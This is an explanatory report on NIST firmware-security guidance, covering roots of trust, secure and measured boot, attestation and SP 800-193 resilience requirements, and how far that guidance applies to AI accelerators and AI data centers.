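# NIST guidance on hardware roots of trust and platform firmware resilience, and how far it applies to AI accelerators

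## What is a hardware root of trust, and why does a server need one?

A hardware root of trust is a component, usually a small circuit or a piece of unchangeable code inside a chip, that a computer's other security checks rely on to work correctly. When a server powers on, the root of trust checks the first firmware before it runs, and that firmware can then check whatever runs next. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, has published guidance on protecting firmware since 2011, most of it for ordinary computers and servers. AI data centers also contain large numbers of accelerators, chips built or adapted for AI training and inference, which have their own firmware. The same mechanisms would also matter to anyone checking compliance with a rule or agreement on AI, where the party running the machines may have reason to deceive the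 checker.

### Firmware and the platform

Firmware is software stored in a device's non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) that starts and controls the device. Almost all electronic devices contain some, according to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), notes that one computer may hold tens or hundreds of small processors with programmable firmware. The draft uses "platform" to mean the hardware and firmware that a computer needs to start and run. This excludes the operating system and the small program that loads it, because an owner can replace both without changing the platform.

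Firmware is the first code a server runs, because main memory is empty at power-on and reading a disk takes code that can drive the disk's controller. The host processor (the CPU) fetches its first instructions from a flash chip, typically on the motherboard. On older machines, this boot firmware was called the BIOS; most current ones follow a newer standard, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI). In *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) divides a UEFI start into six phases. During the first four, firmware sets up the basic hardware, switches on its security checks, prepares storage, graphics and networking, and picks a disk partition to start from. The bootloader and the kernel, the core of the operating system, then take over.

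Some firmware, such as the code for System Management Mode, a special mode of the host processor, stays in memory and keeps working while the operating system runs. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) ranks attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers, because firmware has high privileges and operates below many of the usual security controls.

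LoJax was the first UEFI rootkit (malware hidden in boot firmware) that researchers found in real use. WeLiveSecurity (2018), the research blog of the security company ESET, described how a hacking group called Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, used it against government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. One of the attackers' tools listed the machine's low-level settings, another copied the firmware out of the flash chip, and a third inserted a malicious module into the copy and wrote it back. If the machine blocked writing to the chip, the third tool exploited a known vulnerability to get around the block. At every start, the new module placed malware on the Windows partition and made sure that it ran.

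The malware would have returned at the next start even if an administrator had reinstalled Windows or replaced the disk, because the source of the infection was on the motherboard. Removing it meant rewriting the flash chip by hand with a clean image for that exact board, or replacing the board. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2021) add in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, another NIST draft, that such attacks are rare but increasing, and that they often force a cloud provider to rebuild or replace servers one by one, which can take weeks.

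### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Defenses against altered firmware rely on three cryptographic tools. The first is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and with a sound function, it is infeasible to construct two files with the same hash. In firmware security, the hash of a piece of code or configuration is called a measurement, and the measurement that an approved firmware version should produce is its reference value.

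To create a digital signature for firmware, the manufacturer hashes the image and applies a secret private key to the hash. It publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the signature and the image belong together. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact code, but not that the code is free of flaws, and it shows very little once the private key has leaked. The NSA describes one such case, PKFail, in which vendors shipped computers with test certificates still installed. The private keys for some of these certificates had leaked, so attackers could get past the signature check.

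A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. An organization called a certificate authority issues it. A device that leaves the factory with the authority's certificate can later check firmware signed with a key created after the device was made, if the authority has issued a certificate for that key.

### Where the checking has to stop

The first check in a server's boot process has to depend on something an attacker cannot rewrite. If the bootloader checks the kernel's signature, an attacker who can alter the bootloader can remove that check, so the UEFI firmware has to check the bootloader. But malware can alter the UEFI firmware too, as LoJax did. Adding another check in ordinary software only gives the attacker another program to alter, and a program cannot reliably check itself, because whoever changes the program can also change the result.

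That end point is the root of trust, which Bartock and colleagues describe as a starting point that is implicitly trusted. Regenscheid writes that a root of trust has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". There is nothing beneath it to check it. Designers therefore try to keep it small, so that they have to trust less code without checking it, and to put it where malware cannot reach it. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) gives this protection from malware as the reason so many roots of trust are in hardware. That argument does not cover an attacker who can physically open the machine.

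A common design puts a small program in read-only memory inside the processor and a hash of the manufacturer's public key in one-time fuses, so software cannot rewrite either. When powered on, the processor runs the program, which checks that the public key supplied with the firmware matches the hash, then uses that key to check the firmware's signature.

Nobody can repair a mistake in unchangeable code. Regenscheid also accepts a root of trust that the vendor can change, as long as every change is verified before it takes effect. The security of that root then depends on the verification. A product feature called a root of trust may not provide this protection. In September 2025, SecurityWeek reported on a flaw in firmware from the server maker Supermicro that let an attacker install a malicious image and also bypass the feature called Root of Trust. The security company Binarly found the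 flaw while examining Supermicro's patch for a similar one, and had also managed to bypass that patch.

Starting from the root, each component checks or measures the next, forming a chain of trust. NIST's definition of *chain of trust* requires each module to measure the next one before handing over control. The order matters because code that has not yet run cannot interfere with its own measurement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives an example in which startup code in read-only memory measures a bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. The document also requires that the bootloader have no way to change what the startup code recorded about it, since a corrupted bootloader could otherwise alter that record to hide the corruption.

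A computer may need several chains of trust. A disk controller with its own processor and firmware, for example, may need a root of trust separate from the host processor's.

### One altered image, two kinds of boot

A chain of trust can block bad firmware or record it. Suppose a manufacturer signs a server's firmware image and an attacker then adds a malicious module to it, as the LoJax operators did. The altered image has a different hash, so the old signature is no longer valid, and the attacker can't create a new one without the manufacturer's private key.

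Under secure boot, the root of trust checks the image's signature, finds it invalid and refuses to run the image, so the malicious module in it never executes. Unless the machine can restore a good copy, the server may not start, in which case the attacker has still caused an outage.

Under measured boot, the root of trust hashes the altered image and records the hash in protected storage before running the image. The malware still runs, but its hash is already recorded, and a well-designed store lets later code add entries but not erase earlier ones. Anyone who later obtains a reliable copy of the record can compare it with the reference value, see the mismatch and refuse to send the server any work or secrets.

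Secure boot and measured boot also handle genuine but outdated firmware differently. If an attacker installs an old image with a valid signature and a known vulnerability, a signature check alone will accept it. To block it, secure boot also needs a list of revoked versions or a rule against going back to earlier ones. Measured boot records the old image's hash, and whoever reads the record can decide that the version is no longer acceptable.

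UEFI Secure Boot, the feature on most current PCs and servers, is one form of secure boot, though the two terms are often confused. Its checks begin inside the UEFI firmware. The firmware checks each program before starting it and blocks any that is on a list of forbidden certificates and hashes or missing from a list of permitted ones. This works against a malicious bootloader on disk, but it would not have stopped LoJax, which sat in the same flash chip as the firmware doing the checking. WeLiveSecurity corrected its own advice on this point twelve days after publishing it. Intel Boot Guard, which starts the checks in the processor, would have stopped the infected machine from booting if the machine had had it and its maker had configured it properly.

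According to the NSA, UEFI Secure Boot also cannot by itself prove its state to an outside party, and an administrator who queries the machine may get a false answer. BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, removed Secure Boot's protection from the later stages of startup, yet Secure Boot still appeared to be active and enforcing on infected computers. An outside party therefore needs evidence that the suspect software cannot forge.

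### Attestation

Attestation supplies that evidence, which is a signed statement about a device's identity and state that a remote party can check. In servers, the signature often comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent firmware function that stores keys and measurements. The private key stays inside the TPM, so other software on the machine can request a signature but cannot copy the key. The measurements go into special registers that the TPM includes in its signed reports. The TPM does not inspect anything itself, and Birkholz and colleagues stress that another component has to supply the values. If the first component in the chain supplies a false measurement, the TPM will sign it, so the chain has to begin at a root of trust even on a machine with a good TPM.

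A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a workload while it runs, whereas a TPM helps to show which code started. A TEE is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, shielding the code and data inside from the operating system and from the software of the operator, the party with physical and administrative control. Like a TPM, a TEE can produce attestation evidence, so a customer can check what is inside before sending data.

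Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation into roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision. In one of their examples, a manufacturer wants to run a machine learning model on a customer's device without letting the customer see the model. The device attests to the manufacturer's service, which releases the model or its decryption key if the check succeeds. One organization can play more than one role, and here the manufacturer may be both verifier and relying party.

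The paper also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. A verifier can establish that a server runs version 12 of its firmware, but the relying party still has to decide whether version 12 is good enough to trust the server with a valuable key.

A signature alone does not stop an operator from reusing old evidence. An operator could save the evidence from a clean start on Monday, install altered firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's evidence again with its signature still valid. To prevent this, the verifier or relying party first sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the attester includes it in the evidence before signing. Monday's evidence then fails because it contains the wrong nonce. IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a draft on attestation for devices that request certificates, treats nonces as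 a common way to establish that evidence is fresh. However, a new nonce proves only that the device signed the measurements recently. If it took them at startup three weeks ago, an attack on the running system since then may have left them unchanged.

### Which parts of an AI server carry firmware

An AI server contains much more firmware than the code that starts its host processor. The table is based on descriptions by Regenscheid and by Guo and Tomlinson.

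| Part | What it does | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Runs the boot firmware, then the operating system | Plant malware in the operating system at every start |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the server remotely | Change boot settings or install other firmware |
| AI accelerators | Carry out most of the computation for training and inference | Serve as a base for attacks on the rest of the system |
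| Network cards | Connect the server to other machines | Intercept traffic or send data out |
| Switches | Carry traffic between servers | Intercept or interrupt traffic between servers |
| Storage controllers and drives | Move data between memory and disk | Compromise stored data or attack other parts |

Some power supplies and fans have firmware too. Network cards and graphics processors can also hold a second kind, expansion firmware, which the host CPU runs during startup. A bad firmware image on an add-in card can therefore run on the CPU.

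The BMC is a small, separate processor on the server board that works independently of the operating system. In an AI data center, it usually has its own management network. Administrators need it to manage thousands of machines remotely. An attacker who takes it over gets the same powers, including the ability to apply firmware updates. Guo and Tomlinson name a successful BMC attack as one way to reach a server's UEFI firmware.

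Accelerators have changed more than any other part of the server since NIST began this work. Regenscheid's 2017 list includes the graphics processing unit (GPU), but mainly as the device that drives a screen. In the AI data centers that Guo and Tomlinson describe, each server holds several accelerators, which may be GPUs, Google's Tensor Processing Units or Amazon's Trainium chips. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect them within a server or rack, and networks such as InfiniBand connect the racks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that accelerator hardware, firmware and drivers often lack sufficient monitoring.

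Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device, in which several parts each produce evidence for attestation and a lead attester gathers it for the verifier. Their example is a large router with many slots, only one of which can communicate with the outside. The router is trustworthy only if all its slots are. An AI server has the same problem with its accelerators. If an accelerator produces no evidence, or the lead attester fails to pass it on, the verifier can check the host processor's firmware but has no information about the accelerator's.

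## Which NIST publications apply to an AI data center, and whom do they bind?

NIST has not finished any security guidance specifically for AI data centers. The closest publications are its general firmware guidelines from 2018, a set of security controls for high-performance computing from May 2026, and a draft on AI data centers from July 2026. Neither of the two newer documents contains a laboratory-testable requirement for accelerator firmware. All three are voluntary for companies unless a contract requires them.

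### The documents, from 2011 to 2026

NIST issues most of this guidance as numbered Special Publications (SP) and Internal Reports (IR). Its first guidelines, in 2011, covered the BIOS, the boot firmware of older PCs, and it added a version for servers in 2014. Andrew Regenscheid, who worked on these guidelines, said in an email interview reproduced in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* that they covered only the BIOS, while computers contained much other firmware that mattered for security. He was already working on broader guidelines, which became SP 800-193. NIST (2017) released them as a draft in May 2017 and published the final version in May 2018.

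NIST released a draft of SP 800-155, a companion document on measuring boot firmware, in 2011. Regenscheid said in the interview that a new draft with material on servers would follow, but NIST never published a final version.

Other NIST publications describe working prototypes. The IR 8320 reports, which grew out of the white paper *Hardware-Enabled Security for Server Platforms* (2020), deal with cloud servers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) is about checking that nobody altered a computer before it reached the buyer.

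| Publication | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-147 | Protect the BIOS from unauthorized changes | Final, April 2011 |
| SP 800-147B | Do the same for servers | Final, August 2014 |
| SP 800-155 | Measure boot firmware and report the result | Draft, 2011; never finalized |
| SP 800-193 | Protect, check and restore platform firmware | Final, May 2018 |
| IR 8320 series | Use hardware security features in cloud servers | Main report: second draft 2021, final 2022 |
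| SP 1800-19 | Demonstrate a cloud that runs work only on checked servers | Final, April 2022 |
| SP 800-161r1 | Manage supply-chain risk | Final, May 2022 |
| SP 1800-34 | Demonstrate checks for tampering before delivery | Final, December 2022 |
| SP 800-223 | Describe high-performance computing systems and threats to them | Final, February 2024 |
| SP 800-234 | Adapt security controls to high-performance computing | Final, May 2026 |
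| SP 800-239 | Analyze threats to AI data centers | Initial public draft, July 2026 |

NIST submitted SP 800-147, the oldest of these publications, to the International Organization for Standardization, which adopted it as ISO/IEC 19678 in 2015.

### Whom they bind

NIST writes its security guidance under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes it responsible for standards and guidelines for federal information systems. The standards and guidelines do not apply to national security systems (broadly, those used for intelligence, military command or classified work) unless the officials in charge of them expressly approve. Companies may use the guidance voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson state these terms at the front of the AI data center draft.

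Even for federal agencies, whether a NIST document is binding depends on its type. The Secretary of Commerce can make a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) mandatory. One such standard, FIPS 200, requires agencies to select their security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog. A control is a single safeguard, such as logging events or checking software for changes. No comparable standard requires agencies to follow SP 800-193. Regenscheid recommends it to manufacturers as a design guide and to administrators and users as a buying guide.

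Companies mostly encounter NIST guidance in government contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that contractors must implement SP 800-53 under the federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for government use. Some procurements also require SP 800-161. The firm thinks the AI data center guidance may enter contracts the same way once NIST completes it.

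An agency that runs its own unclassified AI cluster must therefore use SP 800-53, as must a cloud company that wants to sell computing to agencies through FedRAMP. A classified military cluster falls under other rules. A company that trains models in its own data center and has no federal customers is not bound by any publication in the table. A government that wanted to apply these firmware guidelines to every large AI data center would need new legislation or another means, such as a condition on chip sales.

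### Who checks that a product conforms

No official program appears to certify products against SP 800-193. Regenscheid confirmed in the Firmware Security interview that SP 800-147 had no such program. A vendor could call its BIOS compliant if it could assert that the BIOS met every "shall" statement in one section of SP 800-147. Buyers could partly check this with tools such as MITRE's Copernicus and Intel's CHIPSEC.

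The "should" statements were only recommendations, though some covered important protections, such as blocking a return to older firmware. The guidelines also described, but did not require, countersigning, in which the organization that owns the machine adds its signature to the manufacturer's before an update can run. Regenscheid knew of no major manufacturer that offered countersigning. Two compliant products could therefore differ a good deal in what they would stop.

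Vendors still declare conformity themselves. Samsung's *NIST requirements*, part of the documentation for its Knox security products, has a table explaining how its firmware satisfies SP 800-193. According to Samsung, its devices restore firmware code and data from secure backups whenever they detect corruption.

FIPS 140-3 is the federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data, create signatures and hold keys. An independent laboratory tests each module, and the vendor receives a numbered certificate if it passes. wolfSSL, which sells such modules, says in *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 Available Now* that federal buyers check that the operating environments listed on the certificate match the product, and do not accept a vendor's statement that something is "FIPS ready".

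However, that certificate covers only the module. An accelerator could contain a validated module and still accept an outdated firmware image with a known flaw, or have no way to restore an image that an attacker had damaged. A buyer can therefore infer little from a FIPS 140-3 certificate about whether the device meets SP 800-193.

The nearest thing to a certificate for platform firmware comes from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). This US program evaluates commercial products under the Common Criteria, an international system for security evaluation. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) sets out requirements that a laboratory can test. The requirements derive from SP 800-147, SP 800-147B and SP 800-193, according to the copy of the text held by sec-certs, a database of certification documents. A conforming platform must not run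 firmware changed outside the authorized update process. On a server, the evaluation includes any management controller that can update platform firmware, such as the BMC.

The profile lists GPUs among the typical components of a platform, so an AI server might qualify for evaluation as a whole, but it does not offer a separate evaluation for an accelerator card. A certificate would show conformity with NIAP's profile, which is not the same as conformity with all of SP 800-193.

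The certificate is less valuable in some settings because NIAP assumes that nobody compromised the hardware before delivery, that the manufacturer's root signing key is safe and that administrators are trustworthy. A platform does not have to withstand an administrator who is trying to defeat its security. Trusting administrators is reasonable for a company protecting its own servers from outsiders, but the administrator may be the main threat when an inspector is checking an AI company's compliance with an agreement.

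Industry has a looser form of review. The Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, started its S.A.F.E. program in 2023. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the program from the reviewer's side. The reviewer first builds or checks a model of the likely threats, then looks for flaws in the firmware. Deeper reviews also cover how components interact and, at the third level, resistance to physical attack. In one recent review, the team tried to disturb a device's main chip so that it would skip secure boot's firmware checks, and soon found the attack plausible.

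A review like this can uncover problems that a vendor's compliance table would never mention. But it has no pass mark, and nothing becomes public unless the vendor asks for it. The Open Compute Project has also encouraged firms to adopt NIST's guidelines. In *Setting the Security Standard*, Lagar Cavilla (2022) presented the project's advice that makers of solid-state drives follow SP 800-193. In this way, large buyers can put some commercial pressure on vendors to follow the document even where the law does not require it.

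### The overlay for high-performance computing

SP 800-234, the newest finished document in the table, covers high-performance computing (HPC), meaning large clusters built for scientific simulation and, increasingly, for AI training. It follows SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024), which describes the structure of such systems and the threats to them. According to the summary in *Securing AI Data Centers*, a brochure from the firmware security company Eclypsium, one difficulty described in SP 800-223 is validating a machine's firmware as part of cleaning it for reuse.

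The newer publication is an overlay, which adapts a starting set of controls to a particular technology or group of users. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three of these starting sets, called baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53, adding guidance, discussion or both.

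The draft by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) adapts 60 of its 288 controls, and only one of those 60 mentions firmware. That control, SI-7, covers the integrity of software, firmware and information. The draft restricts it to system firmware and system-wide software, leaving out programs that individual users install. It does not specify how to check the firmware or which devices to check.

Some other controls affect firmware or accelerators less directly:

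- SI-2, on fixing flaws, allows for the fact that a computing job may run longer than the period set for installing patches. Vendors' schedules can also delay a fix.
- CM-8(3), on detecting unauthorized components, warns that ordinary inventory scans can slow an HPC system or give wrong results. The draft suggests checking hardware while it is idle, or through a separate channel.
- RA-5, on scanning for vulnerabilities, permits operators to scan one machine where many are identical.
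- SC-4, on shared resources, tells operators to clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning it to somebody else.

The allowance in RA-5 makes sense for finding known flaws, which identical machines share, but it would be poorly suited to finding tampering, because an attacker may have altered the firmware of only one server.

Two SP 800-53 controls fit the problem better, though neither is in the overlay's table. SI-7(9) calls for verifying the integrity of the boot process, and SI-7(10) calls for protecting boot firmware. Both have a blank where the organization names the components to cover, according to the copies of the text in Cloudaware's *SI-7(9) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* and its companion entry on SI-7(10). An agency could write "AI accelerators" in that blank and put both controls in a contract. That would make the requirement binding, but the agency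 would still need to specify what counts as adequate protection.

The overlay also includes twelve supply-chain controls from the moderate baseline, all without any text specific to HPC.

### The draft on AI data centers

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. SP 800-239 is an early step toward them. In it, Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with HPC systems, list the main threats and suggest possible solutions, as groundwork for later guidelines. They acknowledge that AI data centers lack established security standards and best practices.

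The draft divides a data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the servers and accelerators that prepare data, train models and answer requests. The data storage zone holds training data and models. Users and outside systems connect through the access zone, where a gateway routes requests to the right servers. Administrators run the facility from the management zone, which also handles monitoring, logging and compliance checks.

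An attacker who gained control of the management zone might be able to reach firmware in the other two zones, because compute and storage servers have BMCs that connect to the management zone through a dedicated network. The draft lists several known BMC weaknesses that leak login credentials, give full remote access through insecure interfaces, or let an attacker move from the BMC to the main server.

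The firmware threats that Guo and Tomlinson rank highly include a way to reach UEFI firmware that does not depend on the BMC and is particularly relevant to cloud providers. With bare metal as a service, a customer rents an entire physical server and controls everything on it. A malicious customer could use this access to plant code in the motherboard's flash memory. If the provider only wipes the disks afterward, the code will still be there when the next customer rents the server.

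The passage on accelerators is a single paragraph with two examples. An accelerator may fail to clear its memory after a task, so the next user can read what remains. Researchers have also carried out Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, in which a program accesses memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells change. These attacks severely reduced the accuracy of AI models. Neither problem involves altered firmware, so an accelerator could run exactly the firmware its manufacturer approved, report the correct measurement and still be vulnerable to both.

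The draft warns that attackers, including states, may use the hardware supply chain to install backdoors in accelerators, servers or network equipment. It attributes part of the risk to the rush for AI hardware, which has left production concentrated and poorly secured. However, the draft does not cover supply-chain security, the site and building, staff, or the systems that control power and cooling. NIST plans to address these in a related project.

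Guo and Tomlinson propose general solutions. They recommend a hardware root of trust to check software before it runs and to protect keys, and confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect data during processing. Their description of a root of trust treats several functions as one. They cite the TPM as an example of a component that verifies software before it runs, but a TPM does not inspect software itself. An operator could follow their advice by buying servers with TPMs and still leave the accelerators unchecked.

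They also propose "verification-by-design", in which builders include testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the start. The results are meant to give users, operators and exporters confidence. Exporters may want to know what happens to chips after a sale. The draft does not explain how an outside party would get reliable results from an operator that wanted to hide something.

The draft sets no testable requirements for accelerators. It does not require signed accelerator firmware, a way to restore a damaged image, or attestation from each device. SP 800-193, NIST's most detailed set of guidelines on firmware, would have been an obvious source for the first two, but it is not among the draft's 50 references. For now, NIST's work on AI data centers builds on its HPC publications, such as SP 800-223 and SP 800-234, both of which the draft cites.

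This could change in a later version. The comment period ended on September 25, 2026, and NIST's *News & Updates* listed no new version as of November 4. Wiley Rein's public response, published while comments were open, mainly addressed the burden on industry. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* observes that the draft emphasizes the duties of operators more than those of tenants and model owners, and urges companies to ask for flexibility. NIST has meanwhile published a report on a workshop on bringing new secure hardware into standards, so it is at least looking at hardware.

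### An outside assessment

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reached a similar view of the gaps five months before NIST's draft appeared. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The main finding was that they were not designed for AI training. The paper still considers many of their controls applicable and does not propose starting from scratch.

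Two of its six gaps concern firmware. One is the management plane, the systems that control the cluster, including BMCs and firmware management. A successful attack there can spread across the cluster. The other is hardware, firmware and the supply chain. Accelerators, network cards and switches all add firmware that the operator has to trust, and because few companies make AI hardware, buyers have limited power to demand changes. Procurement alone is therefore less likely to bring accelerator firmware up to standard. A federal agency can put SI-7(9) in a contract, but it may have only a few possible suppliers, all with plenty of other customers.

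The remaining gaps concern network traffic inside the cluster, saved copies of models, attack detection, and physical security, including signals that leak from equipment. The analysis covers a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. Its threat model includes attacks by capable states and by insiders. Guo and Tomlinson give more attention to facilities with many tenants and leave physical security to another project.

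NIST's HPC overlay and the Foundation for American Innovation both favor building on existing controls, but the overlay uses the moderate baseline, while the Foundation recommends the high one. The high baseline seems the better fit for a frontier training cluster, where the theft of a model or sabotage of a training run could do severe damage. NIST chose the moderate baseline to suit a wider range of research machines.

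The think tank also recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the facility and tightly restricting access to BMCs. It asks operators to vet their firmware suppliers and define how they will handle updates. These measures are sensible and operators could adopt them now, but they don't specify what an accelerator must do when it receives a bad firmware image. Operators who want that detail from NIST still have to use SP 800-193.

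## What must a device do to protect, check and restore its firmware?

Under SP 800-193, a fully resilient device accepts only genuine firmware updates, checks its firmware for corruption before running it, and can restore a good copy if the check fails. NIST calls these functions protection, detection and recovery, and each depends on its own root of trust. All three functions cover the firmware's code and its critical data, the stored settings a device needs to start and run securely.

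Regenscheid's draft of May 2017 sets out the requirements in detail. The final version of May 2018 may word or number some of them differently, but it has the same structure, according to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* (2023), a guide to the document by the firmware vendor AMI. The final definition of detection looks slightly broader. As given in AMI's *Platform Security Starts at the Root of Trust*, it covers firmware and data that have become corrupted "or otherwise changed from an authorized state". The draft lacks the quoted words, but its glossary already counts unauthorized changes as corruption, so the practical difference is probably small. Anyone writing these requirements into a contract should take the wording from the final version.

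### From protecting the BIOS to repairing it

NIST's earlier guidelines concentrated on keeping bad firmware off the device. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011) required desktop and laptop PCs to check the signature on every BIOS update and to use flash memory that rejected changes made any other way. It also required that no component be able to bypass the update mechanism, a property called non-bypassability. An optional exception let somebody at the machine install a BIOS without the signature check. The guidelines did not cover attackers who replaced the flash chip or altered the PC before delivery.

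Non-bypassability is hard to achieve. Cooper and colleagues describe a PC that accepted only signed updates and locked its flash memory early in startup. Researchers found a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets oversized input overwrite a program's memory. They used it to run code from an unsigned part of the update package before the flash was locked, without forging a signature.

Servers have more update routes to defend. An administrator can update the BIOS from the operating system, through the BMC or, on servers that share a chassis, through the chassis controller. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) applied the same principles to every route. A BMC that can write to the BIOS therefore needs protection against tampering too.

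Some servers can write an update to flash while running, and others hold it in memory and install it at the next restart. Both designs rely on a lock that only the root of trust can open. For servers without an adequate lock, the 2014 guidelines required a signature check on the BIOS before every start and a recovery procedure if the check failed. The 2011 guidelines had already advised organizations to monitor PCs for unexpected BIOS changes and prepare to recover from a corrupted BIOS. Regenscheid also warned in 2014 that an attacker who could not alter the main BIOS might infect a poorly protected backup, then make the server start from it.

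SP 800-193 extended detection and recovery to the rest of the platform. Its 2017 draft acknowledges that protection may be imperfect, or impractical on some devices, and gives much more weight to destructive attacks, which are meant to put machines out of service. The CIH virus, discovered in 1998, tried to overwrite the BIOS on a widely used type of PC. A computer with no working boot firmware cannot start, so it cannot run a repair program. Unless another component can supply a good copy of the firmware, the machine may have to go back to its manufacturer.

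### What the three roots do

The root of trust for update authenticates new firmware. It contains the code that verifies signatures, along with a key store that holds either the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it.

The root of trust for detection checks whether the firmware and critical data already on the device are intact. It needs something to check them against, such as a signature or a reference hash. The root of trust for recovery starts the repair and must be able to obtain an authentic image. It may launch other code to choose and carry out the repair steps, as long as that code belongs to a chain of trust that begins at the root.

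These are functions, so one chip can perform all three. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations*, an online guide, lists several places for a hardware root: processor microcode (low-level code inside the CPU) and two types of programmable logic chip, the CPLD and the FPGA. According to the guide, microcode can protect only a limited set of components, so many customers add a separate chip.

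Any of the roots can be changeable if the device protects it well enough to keep it intact. "Immutable" means that nobody can change the code in the field by the manufacturer's intended methods, though someone with factory tools and physical access might. A changeable root of trust for update must keep working, or be recoverable at the next restart, even if the power fails during its own update.

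The key store can be fixed or updatable too. An updatable store lets the manufacturer replace the public key if the matching private key leaks, but it also gives attackers another target. The draft permits both designs and encourages manufacturers that choose a fixed store to plan for a leaked key.

The operating system and the software running on it must not be able to interfere with any of the three roots or the chains of trust that begin at them, and the platform firmware must treat anything it receives from either source as untrusted. Even if malware fully controls the operating system and submits a forged firmware update, the device should therefore reject it.

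### Relying on another device's root

Some devices are too simple to have all three roots. Under the draft, such a device, called a symbiont, can rely on a more capable one, called a host device. For example, a fan controller might depend on the BMC for signature checks. The host device need not be the host processor.

The host device must itself meet the requirements for any function it provides to the symbiont device, and the two must communicate over a secure channel. If the symbiont starts independently, the host has to check the symbiont's firmware before any code runs outside the host's own chain of trust for detection. The host should also be able to start a repair immediately and then restart the symbiont.

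The arrangement suits devices that have no flash memory of their own. According to *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, another chapter of the online guide, some device firmware is stored in the same flash chip as the system firmware, and the system firmware loads it into the device at startup. Sharing a root of trust saves hardware, but an attacker who compromises the host device may also be able to compromise every symbiont that depends on it.

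A component that only delivers an update does not need this trust. For example, a BMC can pass a firmware file to a network card that verifies the signature itself. Malware that has taken over the BMC can withhold or corrupt the file, but the card will reject an altered version.

### Authenticated and authorized updates

An update is authentic if the device can confirm, usually with the manufacturer's key, who made it and that nobody has changed it since. It is authorized if somebody with the right to manage the machine, usually the owner or the owner's administrator, has permitted its installation.

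Suppose a manufacturer releases version 15 of its server firmware, and an intruder installs it on 2,000 servers before the data center has finished testing it. The signature passes the check on every server, so the update is authentic, but nobody with the right to approve it has done so. Conversely, an administrator might approve an update without knowing that an attacker has taken over the company's update server and replaced the file with malware. In that case, only the signature check can stop the installation.

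An administrator can authorize an update remotely with a credential such as a password or key. Some devices instead accept proof that a person is at the machine, which the draft calls unambiguous physical presence. This proof can come from a dedicated button or a jumper on the circuit board, but not from a remote console or any signal that malware could imitate.

Physical presence can also authorize a secure local update, which bypasses the normal signature check. Such an update is mainly for rescuing a device that nothing else can repair, or for installing an older version on a device that blocks rollback. Anyone who can reach the button can use it, including a dishonest administrator. The draft leaves that risk to physical security measures, which are outside its scope. Those measures would be little help to an inspector if the operator controlled the building.

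### The main requirements

As in SP 800-147, only the "shall" statements are requirements, and a device must meet only those for the functions it claims to provide.

| Function | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Protect code | Verify the signature on every update; lock the flash against other changes; be able to block unauthorized rollback | Add controls on rollback where the device permits it |
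| Detect corrupted code | Check code before running it; be able to start recovery | Log the event and notify someone |
| Restore code | Be able to obtain an authentic image, even after an attack on the main one | Protect the backup separately; log the recovery; avoid restoring a vulnerable version |
| Protect critical data | Limit changes to defined interfaces; check the format; require an administrator's authorization | None |
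| Detect corrupted data | Check the data before use, or watch for signs of corruption; be able to start recovery | Log the event and notify someone |
| Restore critical data | Keep a backup; be able to restore factory defaults | Be able to restore the last good settings; protect the backup better than the active copy |

### Keeping bad code out

The manufacturer or another authorized party must sign each firmware image with a NIST-approved algorithm. The signature must have at least 112 bits of security strength, meaning that an attacker would need roughly 2^112 operations to break it. The device must verify the signature before it finishes installing the image. For example, it can check the image in working memory and then write it to flash, or it can write the image to a spare region of flash and check it there before making that region active.

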